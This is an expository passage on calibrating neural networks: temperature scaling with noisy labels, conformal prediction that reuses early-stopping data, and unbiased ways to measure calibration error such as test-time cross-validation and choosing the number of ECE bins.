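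Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the network still learning useful patterns from correctly labelled images late in training, while it memorises the wrong labels. Its predictions for mislabelled training images changed about twice as often from one epoch to the next as those for correctly labelled ones, so averaging cancels much of the memorisation. The best temperature also rose from epoch to epoch, as expected if training keeps enlarging the logits.

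Temperature scaling can't account for the whole gain, because it never changes which class ranks first, and the final error rate also fell, from 24.8 to 23.5 percent, when 17 percent of the labels were wrong. On five prediction tasks with census data, the gains in test loss were tiny.

Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, on 8,850 chat conversations for up to six epochs. Choosing the epoch after applying the corrections raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, by more than 1.5 times as much as the usual rule did. The result may resemble the one for images with wrong labels because predicting the next token is also a noisy task. Even when the text contains no mistakes, several continuations are often acceptable. Individual runs varied a good deal, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

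### Keeping a guarantee while reusing the data

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction requires the new example to be interchangeable with the calibration examples. Reusing the early-stopping data for calibration breaks this condition, because only the calibration examples helped choose the epoch. The network may therefore fit them slightly better than it fits the new example.

Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, restored the guarantee by letting the new example take part in the choice. Its label is unknown, so the method tries every possible label in turn. For a candidate label y, it goes through these steps:

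1. Add the new input, with label y, to the held-out set.
2. Among the saved checkpoints, pick the one with the lowest total loss on this enlarged set.
3. Use that checkpoint to score how unusual the new example is, and do the same for every held-out example of class y.
4. Keep y in the prediction set unless too few held-out examples are at least as unusual as the new one.

With 99 held-out examples of class y and a target of 90 percent, "too few" means fewer than nine. If y is the true label, the new example influenced the choice of checkpoint exactly as much as each of the others did. The prediction set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, no matter how overfitted the checkpoints are.

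The method trains the network only once but has to store the checkpoints, and a hundred copies of a ResNet-50 take up about 10 gigabytes. In regression, there are infinitely many candidate values to try. But each checkpoint's squared error on the enlarged set is a parabola in the candidate value, so the best checkpoint changes at only finitely many points, which an algorithm can find quickly.

Liang, Zhou and Sesia ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with 500 to 2,000 images in total. They trained on 75 percent of the images and used the other 25 percent for both early stopping and calibration, whereas the conventional three-way split left only 50 percent for training. Both methods reached 90 percent coverage, but the networks trained on more data gave smaller, more informative prediction sets.

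They also tried reusing the held-out set without any correction. This often performed about as well as their method, especially on larger datasets. Adding one example to several hundred rarely changes which checkpoint has the lowest loss, so the two methods usually select the same network. Plain reuse has no guarantee of its own, and the known corrections that would give it one made the prediction sets too large.

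*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no held-out set. It uses each new example in a stream first to calibrate the current model and then to train it. The method guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80 percent when the target is 90 percent, though the guarantee approaches the target for stable models. It suits training that uses each example once, because a network that repeats its data hundreds of times gets no new calibration examples after the first pass.

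### Measuring the final calibration error

Calibration error measured on the examples used to fit the calibrator underestimates the error on new data. In the two-class case, temperature scaling sets the confidence equal to the accuracy on the calibration set, so the ECE on that set is exactly zero. With only 100 calibration examples, however, the confidence is typically off by about two percentage points on new data. In a real network with many levels of confidence, one temperature can't bring the ECE to zero, but the estimate is still biased downwards.

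A test set separate from the calibration data solves the problem, but CIFAR-10 and similar datasets come with only a training set and a test set. Taking calibration data from the training set makes the network hard to compare with published ones trained on all of it, while taking it from the test set makes the measurement noisier.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, reduce this noise without retraining any network, using what they call test-time cross-validation. They randomly split the test set into two halves, fit the temperature on the first half and compute the score on the second, then swap the halves. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results. With 10,000 test images, they fit each temperature on 5,000 images and score it on the other 5,000.

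The procedure gives an unbiased estimate of the log loss and the Brier score for a network whose temperature is fitted on half the test set. It doesn't remove the bias of the ECE, which is larger in small samples, so using half as many images increases it. Averaging over five splits reduces only the noise from the splitting, because all five use the same test images.

Ashukha and colleagues fit a temperature before every comparison because the ranking of methods can depend on it. For example, they averaged the predictions of an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks over several altered copies of each ImageNet photograph. Judged by log loss, this seemed to make the ensemble worse without temperature scaling, but it improved the ensemble with scaling.

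If the practitioner also uses the held-out set to choose the epoch, they can save the checkpoints, choose both the epoch and the temperature on one half, score the result on the other half, and then swap the halves. If they choose the epoch on the whole set and only the temperature on one half, the score is still optimistic, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for doing well by chance on the half used for scoring.

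Measuring calibration error also involves fitting, even on a fresh test set. The true frequency at each level of confidence is unknown, so any estimate of the error must first estimate it from the test labels. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, proved that the ordinary binned ECE does this implicitly. It equals the average distance between the predicted probabilities and a function fitted to the test labels by least squares. Within each bin, this function is a line with slope 1, and only its height is fitted. If a bin contains predictions of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and 70% of its cases are positive, the fitted values are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. Each prediction is 0.05 above its fitted value, which is also the gap the usual formula gives for the bin.

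More bins raise the measured ECE of a well-calibrated network because each bin adds a parameter to estimate, and with few examples per bin, the observed accuracies follow the noise in the labels. Measuring ECE on the calibration data lowers it instead. The calibrator has already fitted the noise in those labels, so its predictions match the observed accuracies and the gap disappears.

Kängsepp and colleagues therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation on the test set. For each candidate number, they fit the bin heights on some folds and measure the squared error on the others. They then compute the ECE with the number that gives the lowest error. On an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, this gave 14 bins.

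Any calibrator can replace the bins. In their experiments, curves from Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression were typically closer to the true frequencies than the binned estimate. A curve with few parameters fits less noise but can miss miscalibration that its shape can't represent. After temperature scaling, for example, fitting a second temperature to the test set would detect only an overall error in the scale of the logits, not opposite errors at different confidence levels.
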